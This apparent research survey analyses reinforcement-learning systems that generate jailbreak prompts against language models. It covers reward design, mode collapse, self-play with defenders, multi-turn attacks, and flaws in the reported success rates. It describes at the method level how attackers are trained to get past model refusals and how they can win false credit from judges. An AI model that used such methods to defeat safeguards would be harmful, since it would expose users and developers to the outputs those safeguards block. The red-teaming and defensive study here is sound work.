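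Suppose the embeddings of those two questions are 0.02 apart, so the reward changes by 50 per unit of distance. If the values of the agent's actions can change as fast, and the best action leads the next best by 0.3, it is guaranteed to stay best only within 0.3/(2 × 50) = 0.003 of a prompt the agent has trained on. The two questions are further apart than that, so what the agent learned from one may not apply to the other.

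The problem is milder if the target model's replies are random, because the agent then learns from the average reward. A rewording might raise the chance of an answer from 30% to 35%, even though each reply scores 0 or 1. Randomness in the helper model has a similar effect. The agent picks the action "reword" rather than a particular wording, and the average score over many rewordings changes less abruptly than the score of one. RL-JACK lacks this second kind of averaging during training because its helper model always returns the same text for the same input.

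### How rugged are prompt landscapes?

Optimisation researchers call the map from candidate solutions to scores a **fitness landscape**. It is smooth if neighbouring candidates have similar scores and rugged otherwise. A common way to measure ruggedness is to take a random walk in small steps and compute the correlation between successive scores. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which studies ways of fingering piano music, uses this measure and also looks for neutrality, meaning plateaus where small changes don't affect the score.

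To guide the agent's search, the reward has to vary between prompts as well as change gradually. If the target model refuses every wording the agent tries, the reward stays flat under small changes in the prompt, and the agent can't tell which changes to pursue.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts for ordinary tasks, measures how accuracy varies with the distance between prompts. For all pairs of prompts about a distance $d$ apart, it computes half the average squared difference in accuracy:

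$$v(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(a_i - a_j)^2$$

Here $P_d$ is the set of pairs and $a_i$ is the accuracy of prompt $i$. The analysis then models the correlation between two prompts' accuracies as $\rho(d) = e^{-d/\ell}$. If $\ell$ is 0.5, prompts at a cosine distance of 0.1 have a correlation of 0.82. If $\ell$ is 0.1, the correlation is only 0.37, so a prompt's score predicts its neighbours' scores much less well.

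A measurement of this kind probably makes prompt landscapes look smoother than they are for red-teaming. The analysis covered 58 to 96 prompts per task, all of which had entered the optimiser's pool of best prompts. Accuracy is also an average over many examples, which hides jumps on individual ones. Suppose a rewording has a 10% chance of changing the result on each of 100 examples, and changes are equally likely to be for better or worse. Overall accuracy would typically move by about three percentage points. For a red-teaming agent working on one request, the same rewording would have a 10% chance of flipping a 0-or-1 reward.

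*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found rugged landscapes with many local optima when language models wrote algorithms. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, most algorithms did badly, a few did very well, and almost none fell in between. The search was over programs, not prompts, but a target model that either refuses or answers fully could produce the same gap. In that case, no scoring rule could reward partial progress, because the replies would contain none.

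The RL-JACK paper provides some indirect evidence about how wording affects refusals. It tests a defence that tells the target model to rephrase each prompt before answering. Against Llama2-7b-chat, the defence reduced the judged success rate of prompts from AutoDAN, a genetic method, from 41% to 8%, and that of RL-JACK's prompts from 67% to 51%. Wording apparently mattered much more for AutoDAN's prompts than for RL-JACK's. However, the defence adds an instruction as well as changing the wording, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

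### Checking for refusal phrases

The simplest reward looks for phrases that signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". With $u$ as the reply and $\kappa$ as the list of phrases, it is

$$K(u, \kappa) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u \text{ contains no phrase in } \kappa\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a **sparse reward**, meaning it is nearly always zero. Early in training, an agent chooses almost at random, and random choice got past the phrase check on 2% of test requests against Vicuna-7b and on none against Llama2-70b-chat. If 2% of episodes succeed, a batch of ten contains no success 82% of the time. Every return in such a batch is 0, so the policy-gradient estimate is 0 and the agent learns nothing from those queries.

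A **dense reward** also gives informative scores to failed attempts. The table compares the phrase check with two alternatives that are denser or more careful, using the ball request. The similarity scores are made up.

| Target model's reply | Refusal-phrase check | Similarity to "The ball is red." | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't tell you the colour." | 0 | 0.60 | Rule kept |
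| "Balls are usually round." | 1 | 0.65 | Rule kept |
| "I'm sorry, but the ball is red." | 0 | 0.90 | Rule broken |

The phrase check misclassifies the last two, and such errors are common in practice. Llama2-7b-chat sometimes began to answer an RL-JACK prompt and then added a refusal, which the check counted as a failure. Against the same model, GPTFuzzer's prompts had a success rate of 18% by the phrase check and 45% with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The phrase check overestimated the success of PAIR, a method in which a language model revises its own prompts. Against Vicuna-13b, PAIR's success rate was 66% by the phrase check and 32% by the judge.

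### Comparing the reply with a reference answer

RL-JACK's reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the target model's reply $u_t$ and a reference answer $\hat{u}$:

$$r_t = \cos\left(\Phi(u_t),\, \Phi(\hat{u})\right)$$

$\Phi$ is a text encoder, and the reference answer comes from a model without safety training. Some earlier systems compared the reply with a stock opening that signals agreement. Chen and colleagues rejected this comparison because a model can produce the opening and then continue with something unrelated to the question.

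The formula allows scores from −1 to 1, but RL-JACK uses very little of that range. A refusal scores about 0.6, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness, and an episode counts as successful at 0.75. The gap between a refusal and a success is therefore only about 0.15, and two refusals may differ in score as much as a refusal and a partial answer do.

Attacks with almost the same average similarity score can have very different success rates. On the 50 test requests that a toxicity classifier rated most toxic, AutoDAN and RL-JACK had average similarity scores of 0.677 and 0.676 against Llama2-7b-chat. GPT-3.5 judged that AutoDAN had succeeded on 10% of these requests and RL-JACK on 78%. GPT-3.5 is an old model and surely made mistakes, but it would have to have misjudged a very large share of the replies to account for that difference.

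RL-JACK's similarity scores and success rate also depend on the encoder. When Chen and colleagues switched to a smaller one, average similarity against Vicuna-7b rose from 0.72 to 0.89, while the success rate fell slightly. Against Llama2-7b-chat, similarity fell and the success rate rose. They note that changing the encoder requires adjusting the stopping threshold. With the original encoder, RL-JACK remained effective for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8.

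Similarity scoring can also give a correct answer a low score. If the target model replies "Crimson" and the reference is "The ball is red.", the reply breaks the rule but may score below 0.75. Chen and colleagues suggest using several reference answers, which would help when there are few possible answers, but no short list covers every answer to an open-ended request.

### When failing earns more than succeeding

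The three-step ball episode earned less than five refusals would have, because success ended it early. The gap is widest without discounting, where five refusals earn 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 and success on the first step earns at most 1. The highest-reward episode under this objective has four replies just below the threshold, at 0.74, and a perfect answer on the fifth step, for a total of 3.96.

Discounting reduces the advantage of failing, but a typical discount factor doesn't remove it. A perfect first answer is worth more than five refusals only if

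$$1 > 0.6\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.41. For an answer that only just reaches 0.75, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.2. At that value, a reward on the fifth step counts for 0.0016 of a reward on the first, and the agent has almost no reason to plan ahead.

The RL-JACK paper doesn't give its discount factor. *xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025) re-implemented RL-JACK for comparison with its own system and used 0.9, well above both limits.

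The exact refusal score matters little. In the RL-JACK paper, choosing at random gave an average similarity of about 0.50 and almost no successes, which suggests that many refusals score below 0.6. Even at 0.50, five refusals earn a total of 2.5 without discounting.

Although the formula favors failing, the trained agents learned to succeed.

Subtracting the threshold from every score would remove the conflict. With $r_t - 0.75$ as the reward, each refusal gets -0.15 and every failed step gets less than 0, so a failed episode always totals less than 0 and an immediate success never does. Another option is to run every episode for the same number of steps. A success worth 0.9 followed by four refusals then totals 3.3, compared with 3.0 for five refusals. Lee and colleagues report that fixed step counts were necessary to keep training from collapsing. They don't explain why, but the stopping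 problem is one possible cause of the collapse.

### A reward from the prompt's position

xJailbreak's agent also chooses among ten rewriting actions, adapted from RL-JACK's. Its reward doesn't use the target model's reply at all. Lee and colleagues took 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless prompts with similar wording, and computed the centre of each group in embedding space. The reward favours prompts that lie towards the harmless centre.

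Let $H$ be the centre of the prompts to refuse, $B$ the harmless centre, $M$ the midpoint between them, and $N$ the new prompt. With $V_c = B - H$ and $V_n = N - M$, the position score is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2\,V_c \cdot V_n}{\|V_c\|^2}, \qquad r_d = \begin{cases}\ln(1+\bar{d}) & \bar{d} \ge 0\\ -\ln(1-\bar{d}) & \bar{d} < 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose questions about the ball's colour are centred at (0, 0) and other questions about the ball are centred at (10, 0). A prompt at (7, 3) has $\bar{d} = 0.4$ and a position score of about 0.34. The second coordinate, 3, has no effect because only movement along the line between the two centres counts.

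A small change in the prompt produces a small change in this score. Moving a prompt by one unit changes $\bar{d}$ by at most 0.2, and the logarithm never enlarges a change. But the score is smooth only because it leaves out whether the target model answers, which can change abruptly. Instead, it relies on the assumption that prompts on the harmless side are more likely to get an answer.

A prompt can also reach the harmless side by becoming harmless. "What shape is the ball?" would score well and test nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore add an intent score $r_i$, for which a language model compares the new prompt with the original request and gives −1, 0 or 1. The full reward is

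$$r = \alpha r_d + (1-\alpha) r_i$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. This brings a jump back in, since a drop in the intent score from 1 to 0 lowers the reward by 0.8.

Lee and colleagues say they chose a small $\alpha$ because the position score, $r_d$, usually lies between 5 and 10, but that range doesn't fit their formula. At the harmless centre, $r_d$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. To score 5, a prompt would have to be about 74 times as far from the midpoint as the two centres are from each other. Anyone reproducing the system would have to recheck the balance between the two scores.

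The agents were trained on one target, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested on 100 requests per target. An attempt counted as a success if the reply contained no refusal phrases and gave a valid answer, and the prompt kept the original intent.

| Target model | Full reward | Position score only | Intent score only | Random choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 74% | 64% | 77% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63% | 31% | 58% | 62% |
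| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 60% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 47% | 63% | 73% |

An agent trained on either score alone did worse than random choice on every target. An agent trained on both scores clearly beat random choice only on GPT-4o-mini, and on the other targets the two differed by one to three requests. On Llama, the agent trained on position alone also preserved the original intent less well than random choice did, which would be expected if it moved prompts to the harmless side by changing the question. On the other targets, it preserved intent about as well as random choice or better, so changing the question can't explain all the losses.

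The results warrant some caution because they come from a single test seed and some of the figures conflict. For GPTFuzzer on Qwen, Lee and colleagues report valid answers on 3% of requests but overall success on 14%, even though success requires a valid answer.

### What happens when the judge is wrong?

A language model can judge the reply directly, without the reference answer or the list of phrases. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 this way in testing but not in training, because calling a judge at every step would have cost too much. They therefore trained RL-JACK's agent on one measure of success and tested it on another.

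Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, used a judge to train an attacker against financial-services models protected by guardrails, which are filters that screen requests and replies. The judge gives each reply a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker's reward is $1-c$. A score below 0.25 counts as a break. Because the score is graded, a partly cooperative reply gives the attacker a higher reward than a flat refusal.

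The attacker writes 12 attempts at each goal, and training compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 rewards. If all 12 are equal, the group carries no information and the program drops it. If eleven attempts earn 0 and one earns 0.3 for a partial answer, the one that earned 0.3 gets an advantage of about 1.5.

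The same formula amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose eleven attempts earn 0 and the judge wrongly gives the twelfth 0.8. The twelfth attempt's advantage is about 2.3, so the next update makes similar text more likely, even though the attempt found no weakness.

Liu and colleagues describe a task in which the attacker has to include a given piece of personal information in its text and a detector has to spot it. The attacker can seem to beat the detector by leaving the information out or changing it. Their training reward prevents this by giving no credit when the given value is missing. On 800 texts from the attacker, an earlier language-model check for the value wrongly found it in 13.5% of cases where it was absent, compared with 2.5% for Jev, a specialised decision model.

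The second problem is that the attacker can get credit for causing the wrong failure. For example, the goal may be to make the target model name the ball's colour, but the model reveals the owner's address instead. This is a failure, but not the one being tested. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 wins where the written explanation from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested such a mismatch. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that the attacker had not achieved the stated goal in any of them.

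These cases show that the judge can award false wins, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected them for looking suspicious. They also don't show that the attacker learned to exploit the judge, since it could collect false wins by accident. To show learning, researchers would have to show that false wins became more common during training. Liu and colleagues did not measure this, and they have not yet tested whether a better judge changes what the attacker learns.

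Training a small model to imitate the existing judge doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained one, Laya, on Opus's past decisions, and its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3%. But a perfect imitation would repeat all 274 of Opus's mistakes. Jev, which had no such training, rejected 223 of them. It also rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited in the wider set of replies, and without independent labels nobody can say how many of those were real. The 274 cases can't show whether Jev was right to reject the others, since a judge that rejected everything would get all 274 right.

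## Do attackers that write each prompt from scratch need smooth transitions?

Smooth transitions can help an agent that revises a prompt over several steps, but an attacker that writes each prompt from scratch doesn't need them because it has nothing to revise. In this design, the main alternative to revision, the agent is a language model that reads the test request and writes a complete prompt, without a list of actions or a helper model. Training adjusts the language model's own parameters. Perez and colleagues built their 2022 attacker this way, and later work has revived the design with much stronger models.

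### One prompt, described two ways

Writing a prompt can be treated as a long episode in which each action adds one token to the end. The state is the test request plus the text so far. The edit distance between consecutive states is therefore always one token, although a token such as "not" can still reverse the meaning. The attacker receives a reward only after it has written the last token and the target model has replied.

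If we treat the whole prompt as a single action, the state is the test request and the episode ends with the target's reply. Each episode has only one prompt, so there are no transitions between prompts to keep smooth. This is a contextual bandit. Full rewriting also leaves a contextual bandit, but here the learner chooses among all possible texts.

Both descriptions give the same policy-gradient update. The probability of a prompt $x$ for a request $q$ is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

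$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid q) = \sum_i A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid q, x_{<i})$$

The left side is the update for a one-step episode with advantage $A$, and the right side is the update for an undiscounted episode of many tokens, each of which gets the same advantage. Treating each token as a step, instead of the whole prompt, therefore doesn't change what the model learns. The two updates differ slightly in systems that clip probability ratios separately for each token, as *Learning to Attack and Defend* does.

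The attacker still needs to generalise. When one prompt succeeds, the update also makes similar prompts more likely, because the same parameters determine all their probabilities. This helps only if the similar prompts tend to succeed too. So although abrupt transitions can't hinder learning in this design, a reward that changes sharply between similar prompts still can.

### Why the token space becomes manageable

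Pre-training steers a language model away from nearly all of the roughly $6 \times 10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, because most of them are nonsense. If the model effectively has three plausible tokens to choose from at each position, it chooses among $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, prompts, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Sensible text is probably not enough. The small token-level agents that failed in 2024 were GPT-2 models, which came before models trained to follow instructions. A newer model can read a description of the prompt's goal and make a reasonable first attempt, so it earns some rewards before any red-team training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model detailed instructions, and its prompts succeeded 33.89% of the time without training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 85% on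 the kinds of goal used in training. On other kinds of goal, the trained model reached 29.35%, compared with 20.87% for the untrained one, so much of what it learned was specific to the training goals.

A capable model can also start with almost no successes. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, a reasoning model often recognised the task as adversarial and held back, and it succeeded on at most 0.5% of requests before training. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that stayed on the task, and the model's attacks began to improve after about ten training steps. After training, it succeeded on 79.1% and 71.0% of requests in two sets. Removing refusals was much less effective than training. A Llama model whose refusal behaviour earlier researchers had removed succeeded on about 14% of requests as a single-prompt attacker.

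### Learning from several prompts for one request

In GRPO, the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request. Each prompt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for the ball request and a judge scores the replies from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Target model's reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
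| "What colour is the ball?" | Declines | 0 | −0.90 |
| "Which colour does the ball have?" | Declines | 0 | −0.90 |
| "What does the ball look like?" | Hints at the colour | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "Which colour does the ball on the table have?" | Names the colour | 1 | 1.51 |

The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The update makes the two prompts with positive advantages more likely and the two refused prompts less likely. The four prompts are alternatives, and none is a revision of another. The calculation would be the same whether they differed by one word or shared no words.

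The starting success rate matters because the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. With 0-or-1 rewards and eight independent attempts per request, an attacker that succeeds 34% of the time gets both successes and failures in about 96% of groups, compared with about 8% for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Pre-training therefore reduces the number of queries from which the attacker learns nothing.

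### Training the target at the same time

An attacker trained against a fixed target learns that target's weaknesses. In self-play, the target learns too, so prompts that worked earlier may stop working and the attacker has to find others.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its production models. In each round, the program picks a task and a target model. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on that target, and submits one. A check rejects attacks that change parts of the task a real attacker couldn't reach and gives them a reward of 0. The program then updates both the attacker and the target.

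*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that judges the replies, each in turn. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe reply that also helps the user, so refusing everything is no longer the best policy. The evaluator learns from the majority votes of several other models, so it can learn any mistakes those models share.

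The Microsoft researchers found that when the attacker and defender both started from scratch, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then got nearly the same reward for everything it tried. The researchers solved this by training the attacker alone first.

The defended models became much harder to attack:

| Defended model | Test set | Attack success before | Attack success after |
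|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained by Tan and colleagues | JailBreakBench | 31.5% | 4.6% |
| | AIR-Bench 2024 | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained in *Learning to Attack and Defend* | HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| | WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| | DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% |

Tan and colleagues' defender largely kept its other abilities. Its score fell from 86.70 to 85.72 on a test of instruction-following and rose from 64.33 to 64.93 on science questions. The Microsoft defender also did about as well as before on general knowledge. However, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that it answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%. When trained against a smaller, weaker attacker, it answered 95.6% of those requests, but more of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded (31.7%).

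The defender also improved only modestly against DAN, whose prompts differ in style from those the attacker wrote. The researchers suspect that the attacker's range was too narrow to prepare the defender for them. AdvGame, an earlier system that trained both models with a different algorithm, reduced the attack success rate on DAN to 10.3%.

Wallace and colleagues report a larger change at OpenAI. On one class of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in more than their training against GPT-Red, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from that training. In a smaller controlled experiment, which gives cleaner evidence, they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test drafts on the target, and one that learned during training. Defenders trained against the learning attacker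 improved fastest and became the most robust.

The NVIDIA researchers did not train a defender and leave that question for future work.

### Why the attacker starts repeating itself

One-step episodes encourage the kind of repetition that Perez and colleagues saw in their attacker. If the reward depends only on the prompt and the reply, the best policy is to send the most successful prompt every time, because repeating it doesn't reduce the reward. This narrowing onto a few outputs is called **mode collapse**.

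Collapse can happen even when several prompts work equally well. Suppose the attacker uses a shop setting 30% of the time, a museum setting 10% and other settings 60%. The shop and the museum always succeed and the others always fail, so the average reward is 0.4. In a simple softmax policy with one score per setting, the expected change in a setting's score is

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the average. That is 0.18 for the shop and 0.06 for the museum. The shop gains three times as much only because the attacker already tries it more often. After one update of this size, the attacker prefers the shop by 3.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the other settings have probability to lose.

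The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Two prompts with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities, so variety survives in principle. But suppose 1% of the original model's prompts succeed and the rewards are 0 or 1. With a strong penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy succeeds only 7% of the time. With a weaker one, $\beta = 0.1$, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. But if rewards are graded, weakening the penalty also magnifies small differences between them. When one prompt scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

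Choosing tokens more randomly doesn't solve the problem either. The Microsoft researchers tried two such methods. One slightly increased variety but was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices varied, but the attacker's main strategy stayed the same, because different words can describe the same scenario.

### Rewarding new prompts

Another approach is to pay the attacker for novelty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the following objective:

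$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right]$$

$R(y)$ is the reward for the target's reply $y$, and the $\beta$ term penalises the attacker for moving away from the original model. The next term favours prompts $x$ that the attacker was unlikely to write, given its input $z$. Each $B_i$ is a different measure of how new the prompt is, and the $\lambda$ values set the weights. A working prompt now becomes less valuable each time the attacker repeats it.

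If the attacker is penalized for a prompt's average similarity to its earlier prompts, it can repeat one of them with almost no penalty. Suppose it has written 100 prompts and now copies one exactly, while the other 99 are unrelated to it. The average similarity is only 0.01, but the similarity to the nearest prompt is 1. Tan and colleagues use an average over earlier successful prompts but add a measure of shared word sequences, which would detect the copy. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that existing rewards for new meanings encourage diversity at first but work less well as training goes on. Averaging over an ever longer history is one possible reason.

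Tan and colleagues tested their diversity penalty and self-play separately. Their diversity score is higher when the attacker's prompts differ more from one another.

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against a weak target | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Self-play only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
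| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without self-play or the penalty, the attacker kept repeating fixed templates, which worked almost perfectly on the weak target but hardly at all on Llama (2.8% according to the paper's text, 0.2% according to its table). Even the most varied attacker succeeded on only 6.6% of requests against Llama. Tan and colleagues call this rate high, which is hard to justify. Self-play mattered more than the penalty, probably because the attacker stops earning a reward for repeating a prompt once the defender has learned to resist it.

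Training against several targets can have a similar effect. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

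Novelty rewards can also make training unstable. When the NVIDIA researchers added one, some runs produced attackers that were more varied and better at unfamiliar goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Conditioning on earlier attempts

An attacker can avoid repeating itself more directly if it is given its earlier attempts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker had five attempts at each goal during training. For each new attempt, its input included its earlier prompts and whether they had worked. The target model received only the newest prompt.

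After the first attempt, the reward includes a diversity term:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T} \cos\left(\phi(p_t), \phi(p_T)\right)$$

Here $\phi(p_T)$ is the embedding of the new prompt and $\phi(p_t)$ that of an earlier one. This rewards the attacker for moving far from every earlier prompt, the opposite of a smooth transition. The history carries over from one step to the next, while the prompt changes sharply. TrailBlazer similarly separates the history from the prompt by storing past steps beside the current prompt.

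Beutel and colleagues multiply the diversity term by the success score. Before any rescaling, a near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.045, while a fresh prompt with a success score of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.7 gets 0.42. They also penalise length, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text.

Prompts for the same goal share a topic, which can make their embeddings similar even when their approaches differ. In an invented example, the first number of an embedding represents the topic and the second represents the style. The prompts (5, 1) and (5, −1) have opposite styles but a cosine similarity of 0.92. One version of the system therefore removes the directions associated with the goals before it compares prompts. In the example, this removes the first number and changes the similarity to −1.

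The researchers compared six attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. They used a general content filter to check whether each reply was unsafe, and a separate test to check whether the attacker had achieved the specific goal.

| Attacker | Unsafe reply | Specific goal achieved | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | – | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| With curiosity rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
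| With goal-specific rewards, one step | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| With goal-specific and diversity rewards, several steps | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| With goal-specific and style-only diversity rewards, several steps | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

Multi-step training produced the most varied prompts of the trained attackers, but fewer successes as measured by the filter, especially when the diversity reward compared only style. It also achieved the specific goal much less often than one-step training. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the filter and ignore what it was asked to find, so some of the extra variety is of doubtful use to a developer testing a particular rule. The curiosity results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

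GPT-Red has more freedom in how it uses its earlier attempts. It stores a draft in a file, sends it to the target and reads the result. It can then change a few words or write a new draft, so the attacker chooses its own step size.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether this feedback helps, using an attacker they did not train. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it tried drafts one after another and read the results than when it sent independent prompts. The gap grew with the number of queries. This is evidence that remembering and reacting to earlier attempts helps, but it doesn't show that small edits work better than fresh prompts, since the attacker could make either.

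### When the conversation is the state

In a conversation, each new state contains all of the previous one, so the transition is smooth in that sense. However, the agent can't discard wording that led to a refusal, as it could when revising a prompt, and the refusal itself stays in the target's context. The state also grows with every turn. With 50-token messages and 150-token replies, a five-turn conversation is 1,000 tokens long.

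A language model can read such a transcript directly, without compressing it into one embedding. In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker on conversations of up to five turns. When they allowed more turns, its success rate kept rising and levelled off after about seven or eight, so the attacker could use states longer than any it saw in training.

Deciding which turn to credit is harder. Suppose the attacker asks "What is on the table?" and the target replies "A ball." The attacker then asks "What about its colour?" and the target names the colour. The second question depends on the first, but only the second reply breaks the rule.

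*Learning to Attack and Defend* rewards each attacker message based on the reply to it, so the opening question earns 0 even though it made the later success possible. The system partly corrects for this by also scoring how well the attacker's messages work as a series.

Xiong and colleagues instead compute one advantage from the reward for the final reply and give it to every turn in the conversation. If one of four conversations succeeds, each of its turns gets an advantage of 1.73, and each turn in the other three gets −0.58. A useful opening in the successful conversation now gets credit, but so does any pointless message there, and a good opening in a failed conversation gets a penalty. Averaging over many conversations reduces these errors but takes many queries.

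To give more detailed feedback, they add two automatic scores for each reply. One is the judge's score, set to zero if the target refuses. The other measures how close the reply is to the test request in embedding space and counts for more in later turns. They add the two scores, standardise them across the group and sum them from the current turn to the end:

$$A^h_t = \sum_{s=t}^{n} \frac{r_h(s) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

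Here $r_h(s)$ is the combined score at turn $s$, and $n$ is the number of turns. If the standardised scores in a three-turn conversation are −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the turns get values of 1, 1.5 and 1. The first message gets a positive value despite its poor reply because the later turns scored well. The full advantage is the advantage from the final reply plus this value multiplied by a weight.

Against Gemma 2 9B, the extra scores raised the average success rate over three sets of requests from 65.39% to 77.75%, counting a request as a success if any of three attempts worked. Most of this gain came from the score that penalises refusals, which gave 75.50% without the other extra score. The gains were smaller on the other models, at about five percentage points on Mistral, one on Llama and almost none on Qwen, where the final reward alone gave 92%.

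## What do the experiments show about smooth transitions?

RL-JACK and RLbreaker usually beat genetic search on versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, all of which are now dated. Their experiments don't show whether smooth transitions contributed, because neither paper compares the same agent with and without merging or measures how far apart consecutive prompts are.

### The comparison with genetic search

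Training on 208 of the 520 AdvBench requests would leave 312 for testing. But the published success rates are fractions of 320 (89.68%, for example, is 287 out of 320), so the test set was probably slightly larger.

Both papers report the results of the refusal-phrase check, the average similarity to the reference answers, and the verdicts of a judge model, which was GPT-3.5 for RL-JACK and GPT-4 for RLbreaker.

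The table gives the judged success rates, including those each paper reports for the two genetic systems, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer. AutoDAN needs the target's token probabilities, so it could not run against GPT-3.5.

| Target model | RL-JACK | AutoDAN, same paper | GPTFuzzer, same paper | RLbreaker | AutoDAN, same paper | GPTFuzzer, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 94.1% | 85.9% | 82.8% | 100% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
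| Vicuna-13b | 83.8% | 71.6% | 80.9% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 66.6% | 40.6% | 45.0% | 74.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama2-70b-chat | 64.1% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 52.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | – | 59.7% | 36.9% | – | 10.3% |
| Falcon-40b | 72.8% | 72.2% | 75.6% | – | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | – | – | – | 100% | 67.5% | 56.9% |

The learned agents had their largest lead on Llama2-70b-chat, which was hard for the genetic systems. On Falcon and GPT-3.5, GPTFuzzer did slightly better than RL-JACK.

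RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer use the same five edits, so comparing them is the closest to a test of learned against random choice. However, GPT-3.5 wrote RLbreaker's edits and Llama2-7b-chat wrote GPTFuzzer's. This difference may not matter much, because Chen and colleagues also ran RLbreaker with Llama2-7b-chat writing the edits and report no significant change.

### How far can the success rates be trusted?

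The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Against GPT-3.5, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 59.7% of requests according to one paper and 10.3% according to the other. Its refusal-phrase rate and average similarity match to four decimal places in the two papers, so the two judges probably scored the same replies.

On Vicuna-13b, by contrast, GPTFuzzer and three of the other four baselines each have exactly the same judged success rate in both papers, even though the judges were different models. The most likely explanation is that the RLbreaker paper reuses some figures from the earlier judge. If GPT-4 was generally the stricter judge, reusing them would have inflated the baselines' scores and understated RLbreaker's lead.

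RLbreaker also had an advantage because it stopped when the judge accepted a reply, while the baselines used their own stopping rules. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on Llama2-7b-chat by giving every baseline the same rule as RLbreaker. AutoDAN rose from 45.9% to 48.4% and GPTFuzzer from 45.0% to 46.9%, still far below RLbreaker's 74.1%.

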